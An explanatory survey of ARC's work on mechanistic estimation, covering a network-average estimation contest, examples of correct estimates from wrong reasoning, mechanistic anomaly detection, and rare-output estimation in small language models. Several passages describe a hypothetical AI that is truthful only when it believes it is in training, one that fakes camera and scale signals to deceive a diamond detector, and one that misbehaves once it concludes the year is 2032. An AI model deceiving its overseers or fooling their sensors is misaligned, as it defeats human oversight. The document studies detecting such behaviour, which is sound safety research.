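Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers made cumulant propagation much less effective. One contestant found that the gain from tracking third cumulants with the organizers' program fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the program also became unstable. With K = 4 the program ran out of memory. Small errors in the means persist from layer to layer and accumulate.

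The strongest published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output. The average output therefore equals the average input length times the average output over inputs of length 1. The average length has an exact formula, so only the direction needs to be sampled. Instead of random directions, several teams used the same 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over the sphere in 256 dimensions. In one team's comparison, such a set gave less than half the squared error of random inputs.

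Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined these directions with analysis of the weights. Its program runs the network on the chosen inputs and also estimates the averages at the ninth layer analytically. The gap between the measured and analytical averages indicates how unrepresentative the chosen inputs are, and the program uses it to correct the final average. This correction, called a *control variate*, lowered the squared error by 17.6%, so most of the program's accuracy still came from the evenly spread inputs.

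| Phase 1 method | Public score |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's separate entry based on cumulants alone | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling, as measured by the grading software | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread directions | 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's mixed method | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| First place after the rescoring (ednacob) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The leading entry's method was unpublished when jamesrahenry wrote the survey. The entry used a similar amount of compute to those with evenly spread directions, but its squared error was about a fifth of theirs. One contestant had proved that, in the limit of very wide networks, no fixed set of the same number of directions with nonnegative weights could do noticeably better than the standard set. The leader may therefore have chosen or weighted its inputs differently for each network, though this is a guess.

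An experiment in the same survey shows how hard the analytic methods are to repair. The contestant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in one such program with the true ones, and the final error became 8.5 times worse. The program's errors had been canceling each other, so correcting one left others with nothing to offset them.

### Phase 2: a shape that suits cumulants

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organizers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest that this should help. With a modest budget of 2n runs, a basic analytic estimator and plain sampling were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 size. At width 1,024, sampling did not match the estimator's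 accuracy until the networks were at least 48 layers deep.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, an August 2026 write-up of an early entry, describes a simple mix of the two approaches: 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. The entry scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, about a quarter better than its baseline.

Propagating higher cumulants gave far better scores. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes the complete method of an entry that stood tenth in the public standings on 10 September, with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The method uses cumulant propagation with K = 3 and never runs the network on an input. By 504aldo's measure, pure sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse, while ARC's example program for covariance propagation scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷.

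The factorized K = 3 algorithm of Wu and colleagues would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to avoid duplicate work, then found that contributions to the third cumulants from much earlier layers could share a much smaller representation. A faster way to multiply matrices reduced the counted compute further without affecting accuracy. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

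The largest late gain in accuracy came from approximating the fourth cumulants, which took too much computation to track directly. 504aldo noticed that an important part of them was nearly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant in each layer. Adding this approximation halved the squared error. The constants come from a fit to eight public networks, and 504aldo does not know why the proportionality holds. The program analyzes the weights of each new network, but it also relies on new networks resembling those eight in this respect. It is unclear whether such a program fits ARC's informal idea of a mechanistic estimate. At the July town hall, the organizers allowed training on outside data but said that a more theoretical approach would have a better chance at the algorithmic prize.

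The leaders' methods were still secret in September. The top entry, by marius_binner, had a squared error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo inferred from these figures that the top programs use more of the fourth cumulants, with less compute than any published version of cumulant propagation would need. If so, they would be analytic too, but the inference rests on only two numbers. The lower ranks are also less informative because they include duplicates. Another contestant counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program among the entries.

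These standings are provisional. The prizes depend on the private test on new networks, which the organizers had not finished even for Phase 1 when Phase 2 opened. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a contestant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November.

### ARC's forecast

ARC had allowed any method but "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 went against this expectation, since methods that ran the network scored best on its deep, fairly narrow networks, and analysis of the weights helped mainly as a correction. The public standings in Phase 2 fit the expectation much better. A purely analytic program beat sampling by a factor of 200, and some entries ranked above it. But the organizers had chosen the new network shape to favor cumulants, so this success is weaker evidence than it would have been on the original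 networks.

The forecast was about the best possible algorithm, which a contest cannot identify. At the town hall during Phase 1, ARC still thought that cumulant methods would probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run. Its most promising idea for deep networks was to spend more computation on the few directions in which the activations vary most. Sampling won at 256 × 32, so a test at that size would be more informative than another round on wide networks.

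## Why a correct number does not identify a correct explanation

In the first phase of ARC's contest, the strongest published entries got most of their accuracy from running the network on well-chosen inputs. The score depended on error and compute, so entrants didn't have to explain why a network had the average output it did. A few very small examples show that plainly false reasoning can also produce a correct average.

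### The right average without a reason

Suppose a circuit returns 1 on each of a thousand random inputs. If its average output were 0.99, this would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so the average is almost certainly higher. But the runs don't show why. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with a short proof would know which features of the circuit matter and could change the others without affecting the result.

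The contrast is greatest for a scrambled, or *obfuscated*, circuit. Sampling still works on it, but nobody can efficiently prove from the obfuscated code that the circuit always returns 1. Christiano and colleagues sketch the reason, assuming that strong obfuscation exists:

1. Take a circuit C that always returns 1. Build a circuit C′ that does the same, except that it returns 0 if its input solves a certain cryptographic puzzle.
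2. Choose the puzzle so that it has a solution of the required form with probability 1/2, and so that nobody can feasibly find out whether it does.
3. If there is no such solution, C and C′ compute the same function, so nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
4. If there is one, C′ returns 0 on a single input. An observer who can't solve the puzzle can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

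The obfuscated C therefore looks just like a circuit that returns 0 somewhere, and an efficient proof would have to distinguish the two. With 100 input bits, the averages of C and C′ differ by at most 2^−100, so sampling gives 1 for both, and this estimate is extremely accurate in either case.

Christiano and colleagues show that forbidding randomness does not exclude sampling. A program could run the circuit on the inputs f(0), f(1), …, f(k), where f is a fixed, complicated function whose outputs look random. The program would always return the same answer, and theorists strongly believe that for some functions f this answer converges to the right average for every circuit. Yet it reveals no more about the circuit than ordinary sampling does. The problem is what one infers from the outputs, regardless of how the inputs were chosen.

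### Errors that cancel

Let a be a fair coin flip, and take two gates, "a AND a" and "a AND NOT a". If we presume that each gate's inputs are independent, we get an expected output of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for both. The true expected output is 1/2 for "a AND a", which always equals a, and 0 for "a AND NOT a", which is never 1.

| Quantity | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a AND a | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a AND NOT a | 1/4 | 0 |
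| Average of the two gates | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Difference between the two gates | 0 | 1/2 |

The estimate of the average is exactly right, although the estimates for the two gates are both wrong. Each gate receives the same coin flip twice, and the estimates don't account for this. One is too low and the other is too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the average.

Suppose somebody notices that "a AND a" equals a, but overlooks the other gate. The estimate of the average rises to 3/8, which is off by 1/8, so half of the correct explanation gives a less accurate estimate than none of it. The same thing happened in ARC's contest, when correcting one program's variances increased its final error.

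A valid argument can also make an estimate worse by bad luck, as the first step of ARC's digit sum did. Christiano and colleagues give a simpler example. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value, so that the best guess for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. A bogus proof that A = −1 would have changed the guess to −1, which is correct.

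Over many such sums, the valid proof reduces the average error. When A is 1, the four equally likely combinations of B and C give true sums of 3, 1, 1 and −1. Changing the guess from 0 to 1 reduces the error in three of these cases and increases it in one, and the mean squared error falls from 3 to 2. On a single sum, though, the bogus proof may score better.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a case in which an explanation gives a nearly perfect number but leaves out the main cause of the small bias that remains. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. If we treat the balls as independent of each other, the probability that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds comes out almost exactly 1/2. The same calculation implies that the small remaining bias toward the left fades exponentially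 over time.

In fact it fades much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t^15 after t seconds. All fifteen balls may start out moving almost parallel to the line between the two halves, in which case they can stay on the left without ever colliding. The chance of this is of order 1/t for each ball, and it has to happen for all fifteen. After 1,000 seconds, 1/t^15 is 10^−45, which is far too small for any feasible number of simulations to detect, so the independence argument would get a perfect score when tested against sampling.

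### Lists and very long proofs

Listing the output for every input also gives the exact average, but Christiano and colleagues consider it a bad explanation. Suppose a circuit with three input bits returns 1 on all eight inputs. If its outputs were coin flips, this would happen once in 2^8 = 256 times. The list shows that each output is 1 but not why it couldn't as easily have been 0, so the result is as surprising after reading the list as before.

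If the circuit computes "z1 OR NOT z1", a single observation covers all eight inputs, because either z1 or its opposite must be 1. The same observation would cover a circuit with a hundred input bits, while a list of every input and its output would need 2^100 entries. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a measure of an explanation's quality should take its length into account, but they have no satisfactory formula.

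A proof can make a result certain without explaining it. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it would fill more than 250,000 pages, and even its author, Levent Alpöge, does not fully understand it yet, according to Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that short, constructive proofs behave like explanations.

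### A hundred outputs of 1

ARC has an example in which it wants an estimator to ignore what most people would consider overwhelming evidence. A simple heuristic argument suggests that a function of n bits has an average of 0, and gives no other information about it. The estimator runs the function on a hundred inputs, and every output is 1. Someone who treats the inputs as a sample will conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

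100/2^n

For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10^−29. The estimator contains a hundred of the function's outputs, but no information about the function's structure that would help predict the others.

If the function always returns 1, sampling gives the exact answer, while the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it can be. ARC accepts this. It believes that such a function has a short explanation, and that the estimator should not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

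It would be absurd to believe the estimate of 8 × 10^−29. If only a hundred inputs in 2^100 gave a 1, a random input would almost never give one, let alone a hundred random inputs in a row. Christiano and colleagues write that realistic reasoning needs both deduction and learning from observations, and that enough observations should override a heuristic argument. They still want to study the deductive part alone because they expect it to follow simpler principles and because it may show why a network behaves as it does.

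Their example of a large sum makes the distinction clearer. Suppose we want the sum of f(x) over 2^256 values of x, and we initially expect each term to be 0. We compute a thousand terms and find that each is 7. A *deductive* estimator adds 7 for each computed term and returns 7,000. An *inductive* estimator treats those terms as evidence that the rest are probably 7 as well, and returns 7 × 2^256. If we later learn that somebody chose the thousand largest terms, we no longer have any basis for the inductive estimate, but the deductive estimate is still justified because those terms are part of the sum however they were chosen.

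Christiano and colleagues compare this to reasoning about cause and effect. A circuit's definition determines general facts about it, and these facts determine its individual outputs. Deduction follows that order. When we sample, we start from the outputs and infer that some general fact must determine them, without finding out which one.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC now calls deductive estimates *mechanistic*. The term covers cumulant propagation but not plain sampling. ARC has only a rule of thumb for methods in between, which is that they should not assume unseen behavior resembles seen behavior.

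Michael Winer of ARC applies the rule to every part of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are active together on a hundred inputs, one may not conclude that they usually are, even if the hundred cases come from a calculated description of an earlier layer instead of real inputs.

Winer is so strict because a model may be deceptive. He wants to break it into pieces that "can't conspire against you". Looking at one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception would lie in how neurons work together. The pieces must be simple, and there must be no reason to expect correlations between them.

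Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are causal and falsifiable, among other requirements. This is a standard for explanations, but ARC needs a standard for algorithms, specifying what an estimator may infer from the outputs it has seen.

Winer's main illustration comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated ones, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2^30 (about a billion).

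Of the first hundred numbers, 49 have an even number of prime factors and 51 an odd number, so their values of λ add up to −2. Someone who assumes that the other numbers behave similarly will estimate S at −2/100 = −0.02. Winer's mechanistic estimator is based on the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values of λ are unrelated. Its estimate therefore starts at 0, and the hundred known values change only their own terms in the sum, which makes it −2/2^30, or about −2 × 10^−9.

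Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly, because no nineteenth-century mathematician could have proved either of its assumptions. Mathematicians have since proved that λ averages to zero in the long run. In a footnote, Winer adds that the Riemann hypothesis would imply the lack of correlation between different values.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the sum of λ up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε) for every ε > 0. For N = 2^30, the square root of N is 32,768. If the sum is about that large, S is about 3 × 10^−5, and a guess of 0 is as accurate as the average of a billion random draws.

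But a bound on a sum does not make its terms independent. Doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so for every n,

λ(2n) = −λ(n)

If λ(5) = −1, then λ(10) = +1, λ(20) = −1, and so on. This chain contains 28 numbers up to 2^30, ending with 5 × 2^27, and their λ values sum to zero. Learning λ(5) should therefore leave the estimate of S unchanged, but Winer's estimator lowers it by 1/2^30.

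A weaker version of Winer's remark is correct. The average of λ(i) · λ(j) over all pairs of numbers up to N is S², so if S is tiny, the values are almost uncorrelated on average, however correlated they are along particular chains. ARC could also reply that the rule for doubling should be supplied as advice.

A bigger gap in the rule of thumb is that it restricts what the estimator infers but not how its designer arrived at the assumptions. For example, a designer might look through a long table of values of λ, see no pattern, and build in the presumption that there is none. The estimator would satisfy Winer's rule even though its central assumption came from a sample.

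### Recognizing an abnormal input

ARC wants to use explanations for more than estimating averages. Suppose a model gives truthful answers throughout its training. It may do so because it is generally truthful, or because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano raises the second possibility in *Returning to ARC*. Both explanations account for the model's truthful answers in training, but they lead to opposite predictions about its answers afterwards.

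ARC wants to use this difference for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would raise an alarm when a model's reasoning produces a familiar result in an unfamiliar way. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared this to a factory rejecting products with unusual measurements without knowing what is wrong with them. Checking only the results would not be enough, because a capable AI might manipulate every sensor that people rely on.

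In Xu's example, an AI guards a diamond, and a camera and a scale show whether the diamond is still there. The diamond is there half of the time during training, so each sensor is on half of the time. Both sensors are on together 50% of the time, rather than the 25% that independence would imply, because the diamond turns on both. Xu then imagines a robber and an AI that controls five levers, each of which costs a dollar to flip. Building a wall takes three of the levers and costs three dollars, while faking the signals from the camera and the scale takes the other two and costs two dollars.

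A small variation shows why the choice of explanation matters. Suppose a detector reports that the diamond is safe if at least one sensor is on. Independence gives an average of 3/4, but the true average in training is 1/2, since the sensors are always on or off together. Each of these explanations gives exactly 1/2:

- *Camera:* the camera is on half of the time, and the scale is never on by itself.
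- *Scale:* the scale is on half of the time, and the camera is never on by itself.
- *Diamond:* the diamond is there half of the time, and neither sensor is ever on without it.

All three are true of every input in training. After training, thieves take the diamond and deceive the detector in different ways:

| What the thieves leave behind | Camera | Scale | Detector | Camera explanation | Scale explanation | Diamond explanation |
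|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph in front of the camera | on | off | "safe" | normal | abnormal | abnormal |
| A stone of the same weight | off | on | "safe" | abnormal | normal | abnormal |
| Both | on | on | "safe" | normal | normal | abnormal |

Someone who relies on the camera explanation will miss the photograph and catch the stone, and someone who relies on the scale explanation will do the reverse. Measuring the training average more accurately can't help choose between them, because both give it exactly. Insisting on mechanistic reasoning doesn't help either, because both are valid deductions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a statement of the form "A or B" often has two sufficient explanations, neither of them wrong.

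The diamond explanation catches all three thefts. But the diamond is not one of the detector's inputs, so to use this explanation, ARC would have to find whatever represents the diamond in the AI's predictions.

ARC intends to train models against an alarm of this kind, so a gap in the alarm could do real damage. Let A(x) be 1 if the catastrophe detector C returns 0 on input x for an unusual reason. ARC would train the model M to make the average of

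max{C(M(x)), A(x)}

as small as possible. If A relied on the camera explanation, this training would penalize an AI for using a stone but not for using a photograph.

Rare coincidences are another difficulty. In Xu's version, both sensors have to be on. Suppose each comes on by mistake once in a thousand inputs, independently of the other. When the diamond is gone, both mistakes coincide once in a million inputs, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.5000005. Sampling would need about a trillion runs to get its standard error down to the size of this difference, even though a deceptive AI would produce exactly this pair of false signals.

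Xu proposes to exploit this rarity. An explanation has to account for, say, 99.9% of the variance in the model's behavior during training. The alarm goes off for a new input if *any* explanation that meets this standard fails to account for it, so nobody has to pick one explanation. Some explanations meet the standard without including the double mistake, so the alarm goes off when an AI fakes both signals. A real diamond causes no alarm because every explanation that meets the standard has to include the diamond. In the variation with three thefts, the alarm would go off every time.

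The proposal still depends on what counts as an explanation. A list of the training inputs and their outputs accounts for 100% of the variance but doesn't explain any new input. If such a list counted as an explanation, every new input would be abnormal. Even sensible explanations can cause false alarms. For a model trained before 2024, "the year is not 2024" was true throughout training, and Xu worried that an alarm might go off when the date changed. He thought the most likely outcome of the project was that "we just get nothing". In 2026, Winer still could not say how the method would work.

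### Testing explanations on many questions

ARC proposes to judge an explanation by more than one number. The matching sampling principle covers many contexts and limits compute, which should make it hard for an empty explanation to succeed.

This works well against errors that cancel in the average, because their squares can't cancel. Suppose the context is a bit that selects one of two gates, "a AND a" or "a AND NOT a". The presumption of independence is off by 1/4 for each gate, in opposite directions, so its estimate is exactly right for the average of the gates but has a mean squared error of 1/16. A single random run has a variance of 1/4 for "a AND a" and 0 for "a AND NOT a", or 1/8 on average, so averaging two runs per context gives the same error.

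Testing on many problems also reduces the role of luck, as in the sums of A, B and C. The limit on computation rules out listing all inputs when there are billions, but ARC allows it when there are only a thousand or so.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues tried to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. They found a formula that combined information about the links entering and leaving each point. It was more accurate than simpler formulas on many kinds of networks. But when a few links had enormous weights, it was much less accurate than a crude estimate based only on the average link weight.

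The formula failed because it falsely assumed independence. To derive it, one imagines picking links at random, with heavier links more likely to be picked. When a few links dominate, one will often pick the same link twice, and then the links can't form a round trip. Correcting for this usually made the formula significantly better than the simpler ones. Someone who had tested it only on networks whose links had similar weights might never have noticed the mistake.

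Sampling, however, passes this test automatically, so the test still relies on the undefined word "mechanistic" to exclude it. A stricter test would require an estimator to beat sampling by a large margin, but that would show only that the estimator exploits some structure. In ARC's contest, the evenly spread inputs owed their winning margin to a fact about spheres, which explained very little about any particular network.

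An estimate can also be accurate without explaining anything. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* discusses a lock that opens on exactly one combination. Someone could guess, without doing any work or knowing anything about the lock, that a random combination opens it with probability 0. If there are a million combinations, the squared error of this guess is 10^−12, and sampling needs about a million runs to match it. The guess would be equally accurate on a thousand other such locks, so testing it on them would not reveal that it explains nothing.

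More questions do not settle the case of the stolen diamond either. The three explanations agree on every training input, so questions drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish them. If we instead set the camera and the scale by separate coin flips, the detector would report "safe" 3/4 of the time. Someone who expected it to follow the camera would predict 1/2, and so would someone who expected it to follow the scale. The test would therefore show that both explanations are incomplete, without favoring either. The rule "report safe if either sensor is on" would predict every output correctly, but it would give no reason to call any of the three thefts abnormal.

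## Rare events and trained networks, where the true value is hard to check

ARC most wants estimates where sampling cannot supply a reference value. One example is its catastrophe detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, all of which must hold. At a billion runs per second, a sampler would wait about 32 years on average for the first catastrophe. ARC's shortcut of measuring each condition separately needs only about three million runs, but nobody can check the resulting estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ against a measured value.

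Even that count is optimistic, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. With a million runs for each condition, at least one of the three counts will be zero about 75% of the time, which makes the product zero. A hundred million runs per condition would reduce the product's relative error to about 17% and would still be a tiny fraction of the runs needed for direct sampling.

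The claim of independence is the larger risk. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions at once, for some reason the explanation leaves out. Each condition becomes only 0.1% more likely, too small a change to notice in a hundred million runs. But the detector's expected output is now about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Low probability estimation* is the problem of estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in random runs. Hilton illustrates why it matters with a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. They could instead randomize the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of. Almost all of these newspapers would fail to convince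 the model, but a few might, so its bad behavior would have a small positive probability. A good estimator could detect that probability without anyone finding a newspaper that convinces the model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, October 2024) reported the first systematic test on language models, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. (Gabriel Wu, the first author, is not the Wilson Wu who co-led the 2026 work on random networks.) A transformer gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score called a *logit*, and these models always output the token with the highest logit. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token.

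Inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators were limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so few that plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

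Two of the four methods use importance sampling, drawing inputs from a distribution q in place of the original distribution p:

Pr_p[event] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1(event) ]

If q makes the triggering inputs 100,000 times as likely and a tenth of the draws from q trigger the event, the estimate is 0.1/100,000 = 10⁻⁶. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The other moves from input to input by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

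The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*, don't look for triggering inputs. The simpler one treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as roughly normally distributed. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the a from any run with the b from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. If a and b contribute about equally to an event with probability 10⁻⁸, around 10,000 runs are enough to see it, but recombining doesn't help if only a matters.

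Squared error would barely register a mistake between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so Wu and Hilton scored estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss. With r as the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.40 for one that is ten times too high and 6.70 for one that is ten times too low. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
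|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the normal fit barely improved on plain sampling. None of the methods was very accurate. On the four-layer model, the best average loss was slightly worse than the loss from overestimating every probability tenfold. QLD remained less accurate than importance sampling even with many more runs, so Wu and Hilton concluded that the problem was its independence assumption.

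"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" still favors activation extrapolation, although importance sampling gave more accurate estimates in its experiments. Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, so it fails whenever the search does. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

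### When the reference values are weak too

Those scores depend on a fit to the true probabilities, which someone facing an unknown catastrophe would not have. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates x with the formula ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss against the true probabilities. They left out each token in turn when fitting, so a token's true probability was not used to adjust its own estimate.

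In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu dropped the fit and scored the raw estimates on the same models and distributions. They replaced the loss with a family that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the fit, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

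They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many sampled internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each stage and the ninth stage reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the model's real internal vectors, so the estimate depends on how well that distribution describes extreme cases. Some of the vectors the method uses may not correspond to any text.

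The new method's estimates were more scattered than QLD's but centered closer to the truth. It beat QLD on all three models under squared error of the logarithms, which counts overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. QLD won under the Itakura–Saito loss, because that loss penalizes underestimates more and QLD tends to overestimate. Both comparisons used the same reference values, so choosing between the methods requires deciding whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

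The reference values are unreliable for very rare events. Parulekar and Liu point out that an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Reducing that to 10% would take 10¹¹ runs, or 10²⁰ runs for a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. This noise is small compared with the spread of the estimators' errors, so it does not explain the main differences between methods. But when Parulekar and Liu filtered out the noisiest references, they found that their method's advantage was concentrated among rare events, where the references are least reliable.

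### Rare events in random networks

Analysis of the weights did much better on random networks in 2026. In their networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output depends on the probabilities of passing that threshold. They ran cumulant propagation up to third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

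When a probability is 100 times smaller than 1/N, plain sampling's typical error is about ten times the probability, so guessing zero is ten times as accurate. At this level, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation sometimes had a relative error of under 30%, according to ARC's summary. It remained more accurate than all the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

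A reference sample can still be used to estimate such small probabilities. The 2³⁴ runs that Wu and colleagues used for their main comparison would contain about 300 occurrences of an event with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. But their networks were untrained, so there was no reason to expect a hidden trigger in them.

### What changes with training

Low-order cumulants describe wide random networks well, but training can produce combinations that would almost never arise by chance. Let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All three have mean 0, and every pair has covariance 0, so means and covariances cannot distinguish them from three independent variables. A detector that returns 1 when all three are +1 would do so with probability 1/8 if they were independent. The true probability is 1/4, because Z must be +1 whenever X and Y both are.

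A third-order cumulant reveals this link, but the same construction works with six variables, where the first informative cumulant is the sixth. At width 256, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ordered groups of six neurons, far too many to track, but naming one of them takes only 48 bits. ARC wants an explanation to supply this sort of information as advice about which higher-order links matter in a particular network.

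A related idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The estimator would then handle the structure explicitly and treat the rest as random. ARC does not think the idea works exactly as stated, and Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key open challenge in 2026. Low-order methods can be useful for such networks, however. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Fischer and others used covariance propagation to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. This shows that the method can guide training in some cases, but it gives no guarantee for rare outputs.

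ARC has made partial progress on trained networks that have a very wide hidden layer with random weights, where only the weights from that layer to the single output are trained. The exact formula for one hidden layer gives the average of the last weighted sum. But these networks apply another nonlinear function to that sum, so the estimator needs the sum's whole distribution.

ARC's approach approximates the sum by a polynomial in the inputs, written with Hermite polynomials. The coefficients determine the cumulants. For a single standard normal input z and the polynomial

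f(z) = az + b(z² − 1)

the mean is 0, the variance is a² + 2b² and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a table of n₀^d numbers, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over ways of combining such tables.

The advice is the tables themselves, which fit the length limit as long as the estimator has to match fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC believes it could learn the tables alongside the weights during training. The problem still unsolved in 2025 was computing the infinite sum fast enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but otherwise ARC needs a way to tell which terms it can safely ignore. Even a full solution would not cover networks with more trained layers.

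### Grading explanations by known accuracy

Small trained models offer a more direct test, because people can measure their accuracy and check whether an explanation accounts for it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They tested 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. The proofs varied in length and in how close the bound came to the true accuracy.

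The longest proof runs the model on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 16.8 million runs and gives an exact bound. A shorter proof has to rely on how the model works: its attention goes mostly to the largest number, which it copies to the output. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. True accuracy helped separate better explanations from worse ones, but only when proof length was also considered, since exhaustive checking would always rank first on the bound alone.

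Their main obstacle was the accumulation of small, unstructured errors. A proof has to allow for the worst case at each step. If a hundred steps each shift a result by 0.01 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof based only on the size of each shift has to allow for 1. A heuristic estimate could assume the shifts are unrelated and use the smaller figure, but it would be wrong if they were related.

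ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has studied three of them closely. Each takes a list of random numbers, one at a time, and is trained to output the position of the second-largest.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 1 error in 13,000 | full, in ARC's view |
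| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial, with no adequate estimate |

The task is to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC wrote down weights that do this perfectly. Two hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the sign of their difference, x₁ − x₀, shows which number is smaller. The trained model does nearly the same, but its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input is in. In the two regions where their precise values matter, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹.

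Because of this small mismatch, the line where the model changes its answer is slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁. The inputs between the two lines fill about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate. ARC got this estimate from a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

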